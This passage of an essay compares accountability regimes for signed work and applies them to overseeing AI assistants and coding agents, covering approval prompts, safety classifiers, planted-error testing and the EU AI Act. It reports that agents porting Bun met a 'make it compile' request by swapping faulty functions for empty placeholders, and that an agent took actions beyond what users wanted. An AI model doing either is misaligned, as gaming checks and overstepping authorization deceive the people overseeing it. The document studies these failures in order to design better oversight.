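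| Engineering plans | Engineer who seals them | Plans and calculations | Building officials before a permit; licensing boards after a complaint | Engineers sealed designs they had not checked |
| Cigna's claim denials | Medical director and insurer | Company data and a letter to the patient | Mostly patients who appealed | Doctors allegedly approved batches at 1.2 seconds per claim |
| Mortgage affidavits | Employee who swore and the lender | The affidavit itself | A judge, if the homeowner objected | One employee signed 10,000 documents a month |

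Each of these regimes made a named person responsible for the work, yet all had rubber-stamping or credible allegations of it. Making someone answerable for work is therefore not enough to get it checked, however strict the rule's wording. The comparison cannot establish whether auditors check more than lawyers do. Auditors have the highest recorded failure rate in the table, but auditing is also the only field where a national inspector regularly looks for failures in work that nobody has complained about.

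The fields also differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all. A large company may pay millions for its audit, which easily covers a second partner and a detailed file. Cigna's doctors were deciding claims for fairly cheap procedures. At an assumed $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50 per claim, or $3.75 million for the 300,000 denials. It would be hard to argue that a promised medical review should cost less, though an insurer might find that expensive.

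Signing without review is easier for an outsider to spot when one person signs many documents. At Cigna and GMAC, dividing the hours available by the number of signatures was enough to raise suspicion, and a regulator could do that without medical or legal training. The same calculation would not have exposed LoDuca, who had only one brief to read.

The right amount of review also depends on what the signature covers. An auditor can test every 40th invoice because the opinion concerns the accounts as a whole, and small errors do not make it wrong. An engineer must check every connection in a walkway if each one has to hold. A lawyer likewise must check every case cited in a brief, since a single invented one can mislead the court. But a lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, while an engineer in Florida who takes over another engineer's design has to redo it.

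## Applying the lessons to AI assistants and agents

Under bar guidance, lawyers should supervise AI tools much as they supervise people, and this works up to a point. With an AI assistant, as with a junior lawyer, it helps to define the task, check the riskiest parts most closely, and not approve work just because the last hundred pieces were fine. But AI assistants differ from junior lawyers in several ways, and these differences matter more as AI agents take on longer jobs with less human input.

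### How an AI differs from a junior

A junior lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can lose a job or a licence. An AI tool has neither, so any penalty has to fall on a person, and the penalty helps only if that person can change the tool or how people use it. But a change to an AI's instructions has the advantage of affecting every copy that receives them, while a partner who corrects a junior teaches only one person.

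Copies of an AI model can also all make the same mistake. Suppose 200 documents rely on the same legal rule, and any author has a 2% chance of misreading it. If 200 juniors write one document each, about four documents will be wrong. If one AI model writes them all and every copy reads the rule the same way, there is a 2% chance that all 200 are wrong; otherwise, all are right. The average number of wrong documents is the same, but a shared error is easier to catch by sampling. If the model misreads the rule, any ten documents will contain the error, while ten picked at random from the juniors' work have only a 19% chance of including one of the four bad ones. A second copy of the model would be a poor reviewer, because it would probably misread the rule too.

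Supervisors also learn a lot by asking questions. A junior who hasn't read a case will usually struggle to explain it, but an AI tool can answer fluently either way, as Schwartz found when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. A partner can learn over the years what a particular junior gets wrong, but this is harder with an AI tool because the vendor can replace the model overnight. Liu and colleagues found more false citations from a later default ChatGPT model than from an earlier one, so good experience with one version is a weak reason to trust the next.

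The biggest difference between supervising a junior and supervising an AI is volume. A supervisor can read a brief much faster than a junior can write it, but an AI can write one faster than the supervisor can read it.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude, working at once under one engineer, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

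The translation added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read them.

Sumner read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These about 60,000 tests contained more than a million individual checks and could run unchanged on the new version. He also assigned at least two reviewing agents to each agent that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

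This changed Sumner's job from reading the output to judging the checks. He confirmed that the tests were really running, and looked at whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the old code and the new. When a fault kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile (the step that turns it into a working program), they replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, which technically met the request without fixing them. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

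Similarly, proof-checking programs test every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to read the steps looking for mistakes. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong one.

The Bun port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but presumably no test did.

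Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that anyone copying this method needs an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Legal documents don't come with tests, and the nearest equivalent, a citation lookup, doesn't replace reading the page. A firm that produced briefs at Bun's pace therefore could not check them fast enough to keep up.

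### What approval prompts catch

Coding agents can run commands as well as write text, so developers often make them ask for permission before running one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

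Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, or 99%. Someone who rejects 3% at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the ten dangerous requests. Judging reviewers therefore requires knowing how many requests they should have refused.

Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. This suggests they pay more attention to plans than to single commands, although they may reject a plan for reasons of taste rather than safety.

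Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated classifier, an AI system that reviews each command before it runs, stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

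The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its classifier. Even so, most of these professionals clicked "approve" on clearly dangerous commands.

The published counts also show that the human check added little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

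The classifier did worse on real cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A person who knows what they meant to authorize has an advantage in making that judgment.

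Asking people for fewer, more important decisions therefore makes sense. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier handle approvals for his own coding but switches back to manual review for work that affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In some tasks, adding a person makes the result worse. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* cites a research review in which AI alone was substantially better at spotting fake hotel reviews than AI with a person in the loop.

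### A procedure for checking

The court cases and experiments suggest a procedure with six steps. There is evidence for each step, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

A team can start by naming one checker for each kind of error. All five lawyers in *Lexos* had a duty to check the citations, and none of them did. For an AI-drafted report, one person might check the sources and another look for missing evidence. For an agent, someone should also decide which actions it may take outside its own project. This approach fails if the checker is also the author, as Seth was, or if an error fits none of the listed kinds. The team can reduce the second risk by making one person responsible for anything unassigned.

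Checkers also need enough time and access to the sources. Multiplying the number of items by the minutes each one needs, then comparing the total with the time available, shows whether the job is possible. This calculation would have raised doubts about Cigna's reviews before anyone saw a patient's file. However, a manager can still manipulate the result by assuming too few minutes per item, and a reviewer with plenty of time can still stop paying attention.

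The check should also leave a record that is hard to produce without doing the check. A reviewer can click "approve" without reading anything, so it is better to have them copy a sentence from the source or note something in the source that the draft left out. Audit files work on the same principle. However, an AI assistant can also produce these records, and a hurried reviewer may let it. Access logs help guard against this, as does asking the reviewer about a few items in person.

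Someone else should then re-check a random sample of the approved work. Inspectors of company audits find skipped work this way even when it has done no visible harm. The sample should cover the whole document, because a reviewer who reads only the opening may be seeing the best part. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which fabrication follows a run of correct output. The model is greatly simplified and uses inputs chosen to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show where errors fall in real briefs. Still, random sampling takes no more work than checking the first page. Re-checking is less useful if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict or relies on the same AI tool.

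A firm can measure what its reviewers miss by planting errors. Anthropic's experiment did this, and a log of ordinary approvals could not have produced its 13.6% figure. The measurement is misleading if the reviewers can recognize the planted errors or if real errors are harder to find. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem after it strengthened its classifier against one set of attacks. The safety company Apollo Research then tested the classifier on another set that Anthropic had never seen. A firm should likewise keep changing its planted errors and hide them from its reviewers.

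Finally, if reviewers miss more problems, the firm should reduce the volume or stop. The testers' performance declined over long sessions, which supports limiting how much one person reviews. Claude Code also has a stopping rule, returning to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The most likely failure is that nobody wants to slow down, so the firm should choose the threshold in advance and let someone without a deadline enforce it.

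### Two hundred documents a week

Suppose an office produces 200 AI-drafted documents a week and has three reviewers. All the following numbers are assumptions:

- Each document has four citations, so there are 800 a week.
- The AI gets 5% of them wrong. Eight citations are to sources that don't exist, and 32 misdescribe real ones.
- Under signature-only review, someone reads each document for five minutes without opening the sources and notices 5% of the errors.
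- In the designed system, each reviewer has 32 hours a week. Software looks up every source, a person resolves the alerts, and together they catch 98% of the nonexistent ones.
- A reviewer then spends six minutes reading each cited page and catches 75% of the misdescriptions.
- A different reviewer re-checks 80 approved citations at random and also catches 75% of the remaining misdescriptions.
- Someone outside the group adds 20 false citations a week and removes them all afterwards.

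The reviewers have 96 hours in total. Reading the cited pages takes 80 hours, the re-check takes 8 and the planted citations take 2. That leaves 6 hours for alerts and corrections.

| Errors remaining | Nonexistent sources | Misdescribed sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the AI's drafts | 8.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| After signature-only review | 7.6 | 30.4 | 38.0 |
| Designed system, after the lookup | 0.2 | 32.0 | 32.2 |
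| Designed system, after reading the pages | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Designed system, after the re-check | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

If the errors are spread at random, about 35 documents a week go out with at least one error under signature-only review, compared with seven or eight under the designed system. But signature-only review takes about 17 hours and the designed system takes 96. Catching each extra error takes about 2.6 more hours, which is worthwhile for court filings but perhaps not for internal notes.

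The re-check removes less than one error a week, so it is mainly useful as a measurement. It can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it finds too few errors to show whether the reviewers are getting worse as quickly as the planted errors do. Reviewers who catch 75% of planted errors will find about 15 of the 20, so the office could cut the volume whenever they find 11 or fewer. If the true catch rate is still 75%, this rule will raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If the rate falls to 50%, the rule has a 75% chance of detecting the fall within a week.

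The result depends heavily on the assumed catch rate. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of the misdescriptions, as Anthropic's testers did, about 27 errors would get through despite the 96 hours of review. A reviewer with the source open should do much better than someone clicking through prompts, but the office would have to plant errors to confirm this.

Volume matters just as much. If the office doubled its output to 400 documents with the same three reviewers, they would have time to read only half the cited pages. About 40 errors would get through before the re-check, five times as many as the current total of about eight.

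None of these figures covers omissions. The office could test for those by deleting an important adverse source from a few drafts and seeing whether anyone notices.

### Critics of human oversight

Some scholars think that human oversight laws require more than people can do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and laws on government algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot reliably perform the required oversight. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms look legitimate and shift blame to low-level staff.

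Green proposes that a government agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight.

One reply to Green is that checking a citation is easier than overseeing a risk score, because a lawyer can read the case but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. His evidence is therefore less discouraging for work that people can compare with a source. His demand for evidence still applies, and a good way for an office to meet it is to test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them.

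In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full.

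LoDuca does not fit this description well, since he could have asked for copies of the cases or looked them up. Doell, who had only a small task on someone else's brief, fits it better, and a user who has to approve hundreds of commands a day fits it better still. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that many oversight failures are outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating that person.

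*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop to people outside it. This would put pressure on those who can fix the system, but a reviewer with no liability would have one less reason to check the source. It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to control. The reviewer would be responsible for skipping a check they had time to do, the manager for the volume of work and the deadlines, and the developer for faults that users could not reasonably detect.

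Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the combination will automatically have the strengths of both. *Humans in the Loop* argues that lawmakers should regulate the whole system and decide what the person is there to do, which might be to correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, explain decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility or slow things down.

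These roles need different arrangements. Someone who corrects errors needs time and sources, while someone who only slows down an irreversible action may need just a compulsory delay. LoDuca's signature gave the court a person to hold responsible, but it did not correct the brief. An organization should have to state its reviewers' purpose beforehand. Otherwise, if they catch nothing, it could pick another role from a long list and say they were there for that instead.

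### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

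The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent or a law firm's drafting tool would not normally count as high-risk.

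Article 14 comes closest to requiring verification in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. Making them aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much by itself, since flawed advice still misled the trained doctors in Qazi's experiment. The article also does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Regulators could still decide not to accept oversight as effective without such evidence, and a test with planted errors would be a fairly cheap way to provide it.
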